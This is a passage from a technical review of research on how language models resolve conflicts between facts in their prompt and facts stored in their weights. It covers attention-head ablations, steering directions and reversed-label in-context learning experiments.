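In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) removed one of the main differences between the two conditions by testing the same network with and without the relevant fact in its context. They trained transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, along with the reversed versions of all but 200. One in eight training sequences contained both a fact and its reversal, so the networks practised reversing facts in context.

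The networks recalled facts in the original direction and could reverse a fact that was in the context. When they had to rely on their weights, they almost never produced the 200 reversals left out of training, despite having learned 19,800 others. Codes that replace one set of symbols with another gave a similar result. A network could recite a code from memory and apply it when the definition was in context, but without the definition there, it could not apply the parts it had never used in training.

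The failure was therefore not due to missing information or an inability to reverse relations. It fits the simplest kind of stored association, in which an entry that raises the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" does not raise the logit of "Barack" after "Obama". When the fact is in context, attention can reach both names, whichever comes first.

Using the context flexibly also depends on training. Lampinen and colleagues gave some networks a retrieval system that always placed a relevant training document in the context. Networks trained on sequences containing both facts and reversals solved most of the missing reversals. Networks trained with the retrieval system but without such sequences solved only about 12 per cent.

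### Work from 2026

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) shows that whether a network can reverse a fact learned in its weights depends on what the network is trained to predict. In standard training, it predicts each token from the ones before it. The paper compares this with two methods that hide part of a fact and train the network to restore it, so that it sometimes has to predict the first entity from the second. One method uses a model that can attend in both directions, and the other gives an ordinary language model the incomplete fact followed by the complete one.

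| Dataset | Attention in both directions | Ordinary attention with hidden parts | Either method, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Invented words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The scores are for facts that the networks had seen in only one order. Networks given standard training scored close to zero. The last column shows that success depended on sometimes having to predict the first entity, as the errors of the fine-tuned Gemini model suggested.

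Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks that could reverse facts probably stored each direction separately. They compared the activity in the MLPs when a network answered a question and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reversal from other pairs of facts. The researchers did not intervene on the stored facts, and they note that a more complex, nonlinear link could exist. Even so, the result is a warning against inferring a mechanism from generalisation, because a network can gain the ability to reverse facts by adding a second set of associations without changing the first.

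A network can also move stored facts into its context by writing them down. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) found the same gap between fine-tuning and context in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the fine-tuned model to recall relevant facts and reason through them before answering. It then did nearly as well on syllogisms as the model that had all the data in context. It also improved on a second dataset that this reasoning training did not include.

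Questions that could be answered only by reversing a single fact remained difficult. The model could avoid the reversal by guessing a name, recalling what it knew about that name in the original direction, and checking whether the description fitted, but it often made mistakes in checking. The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to the model never having produced the names, because on the celebrity dataset Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained it to output the names alone.

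Fine-tuning sometimes works better than in-context learning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 models artificial languages, each defined by a grammar. They tested whether a model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with one error. Fine-tuning was better for most models when the test strings came from the language the models had learned. When the test strings came from languages with some of the grammar's rules changed, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

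Ghosh and colleagues also measured whether the same strings were difficult for both methods. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The similarity with few examples may come from the pretrained model that both methods start with, in which case it is little evidence about whether they share a learning mechanism.

### What the different errors support

An accuracy gap between context and weights could arise because one source provides weaker evidence to the same computation. Chan and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because their networks differed in which answer they gave, not just in how often they were right. But weaker evidence for the rule could still turn a firm preference into an even split, so the experimenter would need to show that the network had learned AX, AW and BW equally well from both sources.

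The two conditions also differed in training history. One network had trained on the test items for up to 200,000 steps, while the other had learned to use new contexts and saw each set of test items only in a short sequence. Because the comparison is between two separately trained networks, it is not a double dissociation, which would suggest separate mechanisms within one network. *Latent learning* avoids this problem for reversals, but the researchers did not trace the circuits involved.

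Ghosh and colleagues propose three conditions for a fair comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning: a well-defined task that the model did not already learn in pretraining, the same examples for both methods, and a score that means the same for both. They also compare each method at its best setting, because repeating examples helps fine-tuning but made in-context learning worse. To provide evidence about competing routes, the comparison should also be made within one network.

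An experimenter could train a transformer on some sequences with fixed labels to memorise and others with new labels given only in context. Many sets of AX, AW and BW would appear in the fixed-label sequences, and new sets would appear in context at test time. After matching accuracy on these items, the experimenter would compare the full distribution of answers to BX from each source. If the difference persisted, the experimenter could train the network further, rewarding even splits in context and leaving out the memorised items. Generalisation from weights should stay rule-based if separate routes produce the two styles, and should also shift if the same components produce both.

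## Language models whose prompt contradicts a stored fact

Language models learn many facts in training, so an experimenter can create a conflict between the context and the weights by putting a false statement in the prompt. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues did this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), using questions that came with a passage of text. They chose questions whose answer was a named entity, such as a person, place or date, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another entity. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war, the model still answered "Germany" to the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?"

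Their main models were versions of T5, a transformer that generates its answer as text. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and sorted the answers it gave with the altered passage into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else.

### What the memorisation ratio leaves out

Longpre and colleagues summarised the results with the memorisation ratio,

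$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitutes. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. If the counts are 4, 10 and 86, the ratio is still 0.29, although most answers now match neither source.

The omitted answers matter most for detecting a blend. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, averaging the two sources' probabilities gave C a probability of 0.30, and adding their logits gave it 0.58. A and B were equally likely in both cases. A model sampling from either distribution would therefore have a ratio of 0.5, and only the share of C would show how it had combined the sources.

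The T5 model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, gave the original answer at most 20 per cent of the time and rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. Usually, at least 30 per cent of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the answers that had been scored as neither the original nor the substitute. Eight were variants of one or the other that the strict scoring had missed, five were other plausible answers from the passage, and seven were unrelated phrases from it. In 19 cases, the model made up an answer that was not in the passage. For example, the original answer for the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" was "the crazy chicken", and the altered passage gave it as "Chile", but a model answered "the oiled bird".

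Some made-up answers may be blends, but a strange answer alone doesn't show this. An answer is evidence that the model added logits from the passage and the weights if each supports it moderately when tested alone, which Longpre and colleagues did not measure. Changing the text can also disturb a model when the passage and the weights don't conflict. When the researchers replaced an answer with another name for the same entity, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", at least 15 per cent of answers still fell into the third group, partly because of the strict scoring.

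The ratio varied greatly with training. On questions that appeared in the training set, or whose answers did, it rose from under 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The standard model's ratio was only 1.5 per cent on questions whose answers were absent from the training set. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. The ratio cannot show whether the model trained with these passages had forgotten the original answers or merely stopped giving them.

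*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may also mean that the model never knew the original answer. The paper also calculates the ratio separately for each question by pairing it with many different false contexts. This shows whether a ratio of 0.5 comes from a model that keeps its original answer about half the time on every question, or from one that always keeps it on half the questions and never on the rest.

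### Reversing one attention head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the components behind such answers. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others, producing 62,992 prompts. A typical prompt contains the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a request for the capital of Poland. They counted an answer as in-context if it contained "London" and as memorised if it contained "Warsaw".

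"Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models" (Yu et al., 2023) tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on prompts that gave a false capital for a country. The more often the country appeared in Pythia's training data, the more often the models gave its real capital. They were also less likely to repeat the false capital if it was a well-known city. Larger models gave the memorised capital more often.

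Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of Pythia-1.4b's 384 attention heads directly raised the logit of the memorised city relative to the city in the prompt. They multiplied the output of promising heads by a factor $\alpha$. A factor of 1 leaves a head unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative factor reverses its contribution. Setting $\alpha$ to $-0.7$ for a "memory head" in layer 15 produced the largest shift.

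| Pythia-1.4b | In-context answer | Memorised answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 26% | 43% | 31% |
| Memory head reversed | 86.2% | 4% | 9.8% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, and it doesn't fit well with Yu and colleagues' statement that models gave one of the two cities at least 80 per cent of the time. About a third of the gain in in-context answers came from prompts on which the model had previously given neither city, so the head did more than favour Warsaw over London. Yu and colleagues found that its weights promote geographical words in general, so reversing the head may also have suppressed other places associated with Poland.

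Reversing a head is also a different test from removing it. If the head adds 2 to Warsaw's logit relative to London's, removing it reduces Warsaw's lead by 2. Multiplying its output by $-0.7$ reduces the lead by 3.4, because the head now adds 1.4 to London's logit relative to Warsaw's, an effect that no component of the unmodified model supplied. The experiment shows that the head's output can control the answer, but it does not measure how much the model normally relies on the head.

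Shifting answers the other way was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only from 43 to 50 per cent. Strengthening an "in-context head" in layer 19 raised in-context answers by 12 points and lowered memorised ones by about 20, so some memorised answers must have been replaced by answers that were neither memorised nor in-context.

The same settings failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects. Both in-context and memorised answers became less common, and invalid answers increased. If the memory head were part of a general route from stored facts to answers, reversing it should have made in-context answers more common here too. The head seems to serve a narrower purpose, probably recalling geography.

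### Heads that hold back the copied word

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the CounterFact dataset. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with the false "Google" or the true "Apple". They tested 10,000 such prompts on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and ran the same experiments on Pythia-6.9B.

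GPT-2 favoured the false word in 96 per cent of cases. To find out why, Ortu and colleagues applied the unembedding to each component's output and compared how each output affected the two words. The first five layers contributed almost nothing to the difference. In later layers, attention mattered more than the MLPs, and a few heads dominated. Several, including head 0 in layer 10, strongly favoured "Google". Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, supplied about 70 per cent of the attention heads' total support for "Apple" over "Google".

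These two heads attended to "Google" in the prompt and each lowered its logit by about 1.1, rather than supplying the word "Apple". An experimenter who recorded only the difference between the two logits would have mistaken this suppression for recall, because lowering the "Google" logit by 1 changes the difference as much as raising the "Apple" logit by 1.

Removing both heads reduced true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by 5 increased true answers to about 50 per cent. In Pythia, the same change to three heads increased true answers from 30 to about 50 per cent. The heads therefore help control which answer the model gives, but they work by suppressing a word in the context, so "Apple" must come from elsewhere.

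Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated these experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). They found that without the false statement, GPT-2's first choice was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts the model knew. They rebuilt the dataset and reproduced the main results for both models. But their new filter also excluded every prompt on which a model preferred a third word, so the dataset could not show blends before the intervention.

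Once the researchers intervened, GPT-2 gave some answers that matched neither the stored fact nor the false statement in the prompt. In one experiment, they followed the false statement with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and again multiplied the two heads' attention by 5. The table gives GPT-2's answers to 4,329 such prompts.

| GPT-2 small, question prompts | True answer | False answer from the prompt | Neither |
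|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Suppressing heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The true answer now makes up 94 per cent of the answers that match one of the two sources, but only 64 per cent of all answers. The model gave the false answer on 1,996 fewer prompts and the true answer on only 593 more. Suppressing the false answer should have this effect. If "Google" has a logit of 10, an unrelated word 8 and "Apple" 7, lowering "Google" by 4 makes the unrelated word the top answer. A gate that weakened the influence of the context and strengthened that of stored knowledge should have produced more true answers.

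Dotsinski and colleagues also found a flaw in the original prompts. More than half concerned cars, computers or electronics, products whose names often include the maker, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so a model could also find the true answer in the prompt. Strengthening the two heads made the true answer more common than the false one in those categories and in internet and telecommunications, but not in the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the researchers found no comparably influential heads. Disabling the head that most favoured the false word, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.

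At least one attention head may help the model use both its prompt and its stored facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces how GPT-2 small recalls the capital of a country. Head 0 in layer 10, which favoured the false word in Ortu and colleagues' prompts, helps pass on the information needed for this recall. It is also active in tasks that depend only on the context. This is a reason to test both abilities after removing the head, though it doesn't prove that both need it.

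### A direction that sets reliance on the context

A component that selects between the context and a stored fact should be able to change the answer without encoding the answer itself. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, searched for such a component by telling the model which source to use. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow these instructions and counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model answered correctly under both, which in this example meant "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to rely on it.

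They then ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction. At the last token, they patched the outputs of attention layers from one run into the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. These layers apparently carried the instruction rather than the answer, because when the patch made the model answer from the context, "London" remained improbable until after layer 24.

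Next, they trained a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16, a vector $u$ of length 1, so that exchanging the component along it between two runs would switch the answer. They could then leave out the instruction and set this component by hand:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + c\,u.$$

Here $h$ is the original state, and $c$ is 6 to make the model rely on the context or $-6$ to make it ignore the context. If the component of $h$ along $u$ is 4, setting it to $-6$ moves the state by $-10$ along $u$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged.

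Setting this one number gave the right pair of answers 83 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when the fine-tuned model received instructions. The same direction worked 73 per cent of the time in the original instruct model, which had never been trained on the task. Minder and colleagues also found such directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across Llama versions and prompting methods, task performance had a correlation of 0.908 with how widely the two instructions separated the states along $u$.

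Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a gate. It gives stronger evidence than scaling a memory head does, because the same small change works for many facts and in both directions. But it does not show that the model forms both answers before one is selected. Minder and colleagues suspect that layer 24 reads the instruction and then loads the answer the instruction calls for. If so, the selection happens before retrieval, and the other answer may never form.

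To see whether the same layers load the stored answer and the answer in the context, the researchers patched layers between prompts with the same instruction but different answers. One pair of prompts asked for the capitals of France and Italy and told the model to ignore the context. Another pair told it to rely on the context, which gave either London or Rome as the capital of France. The layers that transferred the stored answer partly differed from those that transferred the answer in the context, which suggests partly different mechanisms. However, neither transfer worked well without layer 24. The two mechanisms may use different heads in that layer, but patching a whole layer cannot show whether they do.

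Two settings of $c$ also cannot show whether the control acts abruptly or gradually. An experimenter could raise $c$ gradually from $-6$ to 6 and record the probability of every answer. If the probability of a third answer peaked between these values, that would rule out a mixture of two predictions.

### Heads whose effect depends on the prompt

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against dividing heads into memory heads and context heads. The researchers asked a Gemma model for the capitals of countries under three conditions: with no false information, after one false sentence, and after a coherent paragraph of invented evidence for the wrong city. They removed components by setting their outputs to zero and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

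Removing almost any layer's attention or MLP made the stored answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely after a false paragraph. After one false sentence, some removals made the stored answer more likely and others made it less likely. Only six of the 26 attention layers and one of the 26 MLPs favoured the context in all three conditions, meaning that removing them always made the stored answer more likely.

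This pattern alone doesn't show that the layers change their role. Without a conflict, Gemma named the right capital 94 per cent of the time, so damage could hardly improve its score. After a false paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of about 0.03, which could hardly fall. Damage that only made the model less certain would lower the first figure and raise the second.

Results for individual heads are harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained one false sentence. They then removed the same heads in the paragraph condition.

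| Head removed | One sentence: false answer | One sentence: stored answer | Paragraph: false answer | Paragraph: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these "context heads", but they are memory heads in Yu and colleagues' sense, because removing them favoured the false answer after a one-sentence prompt. After a paragraph, removing two of them had the opposite effect. Removing either of those two to make the model follow its context would therefore work with the one-sentence prompt but fail with the paragraph.

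The table also shows probability moving to and from other answers. Removing the first head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.18 but lowered that of the stored answer by only 0.03. Because the changes must add up to zero, other answers must have lost 0.15, so most of the false answer's gain came from answers that matched neither source.

Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads contribute to both kinds of answer at once, which they call superposition. This is plausible, but the reversed effects have another possible explanation. Removing a head changes the input to every later layer, so its total effect includes the resulting changes in other components' outputs. A head might always push directly towards the stored answer, while a later head that depends on it pushes more strongly the other way when the prompt includes a paragraph. Measuring each head's direct effect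 on the logits in both conditions would distinguish these explanations. Under either one, the label "memory head" describes a head's effect on a particular kind of prompt and may not hold for others.

### Running the model twice

Such dependence between heads also makes it hard to combine interventions. Li and colleagues ranked heads whose individual removal consistently made the stored answer more likely. When the prompt contained a false paragraph, removing the top-ranked head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

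Their method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), is designed to avoid this. It first uses only four examples to select about five heads to strengthen or weaken, excluding any head that has the wrong effect in one of the conditions. The model then processes the prompt twice. JuICE saves the selected heads' outputs during the first run, which is unmodified. During the second, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads, with a negative scale for those it should weaken.

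The saved copies matter when intervening on one head changes what a later head does. For example, head B might add 2 to the false answer's logit in the unmodified run, but add 1 to the stored answer's logit instead when an earlier head A is removed. Removing both heads would also remove the 1 that B now adds to the stored answer. Subtracting B's saved output from the unmodified run lowers the false answer's logit by 2 and keeps that contribution.

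Li and colleagues compared JuICE with a version of it that needs only one run and with PH3, an earlier method that removes attention heads. They measured how often Gemma gave the correct stored answer, as a percentage averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Gemma | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Intervention in one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
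| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

Li and colleagues chose the heads for JuICE using only the examples about capitals, but the same heads worked for athletes, authors and companies. They also used the method to increase reliance on the context. On five datasets that reward this, it raised Gemma's average score from 45.0 to 66.2 per cent.

JuICE's success qualifies the case against specialised heads. Some heads reverse their effect between prompts, but others have a consistent effect across several kinds of conflict and fact. The results also show that the stored answer can still be recovered even when the unmodified model almost never gives it.

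### Two tasks in one head

To explain how one attention head could support both recalling stored facts and copying from the context, Li and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that has to do both. The input for either task ends with the same token, $q$. In a conflict, the input also contains an earlier $q$ followed by a token $b$, and a subject $s$ with a stored fact. Copying gives the answer $b$, while recall gives the fact about $s$.

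The two heads together form an induction head, so the second attends to $b$ with a score of $C_1$. It also attends to the subject $s$ with a score of $C_2$. Its output weights copy $b$ with strength $C_3$ and convert $s$ into its fact with strength $C_4$. Since attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, the model gives the stored fact if

$$e^{C_1}C_3 < e^{C_2}C_4$$

and otherwise copies $b$. With $C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = 2$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, the two sides are 20.1 and 14.8, so the model copies. Raising $C_4$ to 3 makes the right side 22.2, and the model recalls the fact. Li and colleagues prove that training can produce such a second layer in a simplified setting, with a perfect first layer and linear attention.

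Removing the second head would destroy both abilities, so an experimenter who ablated whole heads would find one shared circuit. But changing $C_4$ strengthens recall while the strength of copying stays at $C_3$. By this report's definition, the model contains two routes if we count terms in a weight matrix as its parts, but only one if we count heads. Even the terms are not fully separate, because raising $C_2$ draws attention away from $b$. So finding that a head contributes to both answers does not by itself show that the computation inside the head is blended.

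### How recent models respond

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that a model's reliance on its context depends heavily on the prompt. In Li and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Llama 3 8B gave the correct stored answer 78.7 per cent of the time without a conflict, 11.0 per cent after one false sentence and 0.4 per cent after a false paragraph.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models on 450 factual questions about directors, authors and similar topics. He argues that earlier studies disagree because they mix three situations. In the first, a model sees only a false document. In the second, it has already answered the question before it sees the document. In the third, an instruction specifies which source to use. The table shows how often each model followed the false document. The last column is based on 100 of the questions.

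| Model | Correct without a document | Document alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 63% |

These results should be treated with caution because the paper is a preprint by a single author and some of its figures are wrong or inconsistent. It attributes to Longpre and colleagues a finding that seven models ignored the document 47 per cent of the time, but their main results range from almost zero to 75 per cent and include no such average. It also states in one place that GPT-5.5 followed the document for 94.6 per cent of well-known facts after answering first, but its table gives 71.0 per cent for those facts and 94.6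 per cent for obscure ones.

A larger problem, shown in the first column, is that the models could answer only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly from memory. In many trials, the document therefore competed with a wrong answer or no answer at all. Following the document in those trials is not evidence of how a model resolves a conflict with a fact it has stored.

In the second situation, the model's first answer becomes part of the prompt, so the model can repeat it by copying. A model that keeps to its first answer may therefore be choosing between two items in its context, rather than between its context and a stored fact. An experimenter could test this by inserting a random wrong answer as the model's first reply and checking whether the model repeats it as often as it repeats its own answers.

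For prompts that tell the model to use its own knowledge, the paper calculates each model's overall rate only from answers that matched one of the two sources, but its rates for groups of questions include all answers, as does the table above. Comparing the two sets of figures implies that about 34 of Claude's 100 answers and 49 of Gemini's fell into the third category, matching neither source. These may mostly be the models' own wrong guesses, given how many questions they couldn't answer. In the second situation, 25.5 per cent of DeepSeek's answers matched neither source, compared with at most 5.9 per cent for the other models.

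These objections don't explain away the effect of instructions, at least for three of the models. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the document on nearly every question when told to rely on it, and on only 5% or 6% of questions when told not to. The questions and documents were the same, so neither missing knowledge nor an unconvincing document can explain the difference. This agrees with Minder and colleagues' finding that an instruction can change which source a model uses.

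After answering first, four models also followed the document less often for well-known facts. Claude's rate fell from 95.3 per cent for the least popular subjects to 71.7 per cent for the most popular. Yu and colleagues found a similar frequency effect in much smaller models. Either adding logits or a gate could produce this effect, as with common and rare classes in small transformers. The models were also more likely to know the popular facts, so the trend partly reflects which questions involved a real conflict.

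### Control without separate routes

A control point is a place where an intervention changes how much the model relies on the context versus its weights. Finding one does not establish that there are two routes, because a single attention head could produce both answers. For the question about France, the head could attend to "London" in the false statement, or attend to "France" and retrieve "Paris" from it. A signal from an earlier layer could determine which one it attends to. Changing that signal would reliably switch the answer in either direction, and removing the head would eliminate both answers.

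A double dissociation between two tests that involve no conflict would be better evidence for two routes. The first would test recall with an ordinary question and no false statement in the prompt. The second would test use of the context with a question about an invented country whose capital appears only in the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested PH3, which tries to make models favour stored answers by removing heads that seem to promote the context. In Gemma, this also reduced correct recall when there was no conflict from 78.1 to 61.2 per cent, so some of those heads must have helped with recall too. In Llama 2 7B, recall fell only from 82.5 to 80.6 per cent, and in Llama 3 8B it rose from 78.7 to 80.7. The heads that promote the context may therefore be more separable from recall in the Llama models than in Gemma. But this is a single dissociation, because the researchers did not test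 whether removing the heads that promote stored answers would leave the models able to use unfamiliar information in a prompt.

The direction Minder and colleagues found could control two separate routes or a single retrieval step that draws on either source. Their patching results fit something in between, where the stored answer and the answer in the context pass through partly different layers but both depend on layer 24. Steering along the direction cannot show how much of that layer the two answers share, because successful steering leaves the components that produce each answer intact.

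## Language models shown examples with reversed labels

A prompt can contradict what a model has learned about a whole task as well as a single fact. Suppose a prompt lists film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and ends with a new review for the model to label. If the experimenter reverses every label, the examples support "negative" for a favourable review, while the usual meaning of the words supports "positive". In the Flip test for small networks, the model could copy the label next to another drawing of the same character. Here the final review is new, so the model has to generalise from the other reviews.

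Experimenters also use random labels, which favour neither mapping, and arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". Arbitrary labels test whether a model can learn a mapping from examples when the labels have no relevant meaning, while reversed labels test whether a mapping learned from examples overrides one stored in the weights.

### Random, reversed and arbitrary labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 examples from each of 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, and they concluded that the models hardly relied on the pairing of inputs and labels. The examples still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

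Random labels are a weak test of this conclusion. In a two-label task, about half of them are correct, so they support the usual mapping and the reversed one equally. A model that used the pairings as evidence could therefore still follow the usual mapping, as could one that didn't use them. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 per cent of its classification performance, although it still did better than with no examples.

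Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed fully reversed examples should score below 50 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. The largest version of Google's PaLM fell to 31 per cent, while the GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. The researchers concluded that only large models can override the learned meaning of labels.

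Larger models also handled arbitrary labels better. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels, but the tuned models no longer fell below chance with reversed ones. Tuning had improved their ability to use the examples, but it had strengthened their preference for the usual meanings even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, although that training included none.

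Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping. They measured recognition with random labels, and learning with arbitrary labels (numbers, letters or symbols) reassigned to the classes for each prompt. Across 16 datasets, performance with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, while performance with arbitrary labels rose with model size and, in large models, with the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the usual ones.

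These different trends don't establish two mechanisms. Larger models might recognise tasks better but also respond more to random labels, and the two effects could cancel out. Pan and colleagues note that learning a mapping may be an advanced form of recognition. More direct evidence comes from *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), which identifies different attention heads for the two abilities. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, and the learning heads attend more to the item the model has to classify.

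### Probabilities after each example

A final accuracy score can hide most of the examples' effect. If the probability of the reversed label rises from 0.01 to 0.49, accuracy doesn't change, but a further rise to 0.51 flips the answer. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore recorded the models' probabilities after every example, from none to as many as would fit in the context.

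Kossen and colleagues found that random labels reduced the probability of the correct answer on almost every task that the models could do with ordinary examples, and that the reduction grew with more examples. They suggest that Min and colleagues missed this because they used only 16 examples and mostly smaller models, and did not measure probabilities. When the labels were reversed, even models with 7 billion parameters could predict the reversed answer better than chance, contrary to the claim that small models ignore such examples.

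But the stored preference for the usual labels persisted. Kossen and colleagues measured the entropy of each prediction, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several labels. Entropy levelled off at a higher value with reversed labels than with the usual ones. For the model Falcon-40B on film reviews, the average gap was 0.39, about how much entropy rises when the probability of one of two labels falls from 0.99 to 0.84. Instructions explaining the reversal helped at first but stopped helping as examples accumulated.

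The higher entropy also means that at least some individual predictions were uncertain, so the averages do not come entirely from confident answers in opposite directions.

Either averaging probabilities through a fixed gate or adding logits could produce the plateau. A fixed gate limits the context's influence. Adding logits would also produce a plateau if the context's contribution had a limit. This is plausible because an attention head averages what it attends to, so repeating the same evidence need not keep increasing its output.

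Suppose the examples eventually favour their label by 5 logits, and the stored meaning favours the usual label by 3. The table compares adding these logits with averaging the corresponding probabilities, where the context has a weight of 0.88 in the average.

| Labels in the examples | Logits added | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.9997 | 0.99 |
| Arbitrary | 0.993 | 0.93 |
| Reversed | 0.88 | 0.88 |

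Both methods put arbitrary labels between usual and reversed labels, and Kossen and colleagues found that the speed of learning for arbitrary labels was also in between. The methods differ in how far apart the values are. Under addition, the log-odds for arbitrary labels (the difference between the two logits) are exactly midway between those for usual and reversed labels if the examples contribute equally in all three cases. Kossen and colleagues' curves do not test this, because they average over many prompts and the researchers did not compare them in this way.

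The order of the examples also matters. When the labels changed halfway through, either from usual to reversed or from reversed to usual, the models leaned towards the later mapping. They had seen equal numbers of both kinds of example, so they gave more weight to the recent ones.

### Why a steep curve need not be a switch

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the effect of examples as accumulating evidence. If $p$ is the model's belief in the mapping that the examples demonstrate, then after $N$ examples

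$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the initial preference, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly additional examples lose their value. Suppose $b=-4$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0$, so every example adds the same amount of evidence. The belief is 0.02 with no examples, 0.12 after four, 0.50 after eight, 0.88 after 12 and 0.98 after 16. The middle of the curve looks like a switch, although the evidence accumulates at a constant rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 instead, doubling the total evidence takes four times as many examples, so a curve measured over few examples may seem to level off before it reaches any limit.

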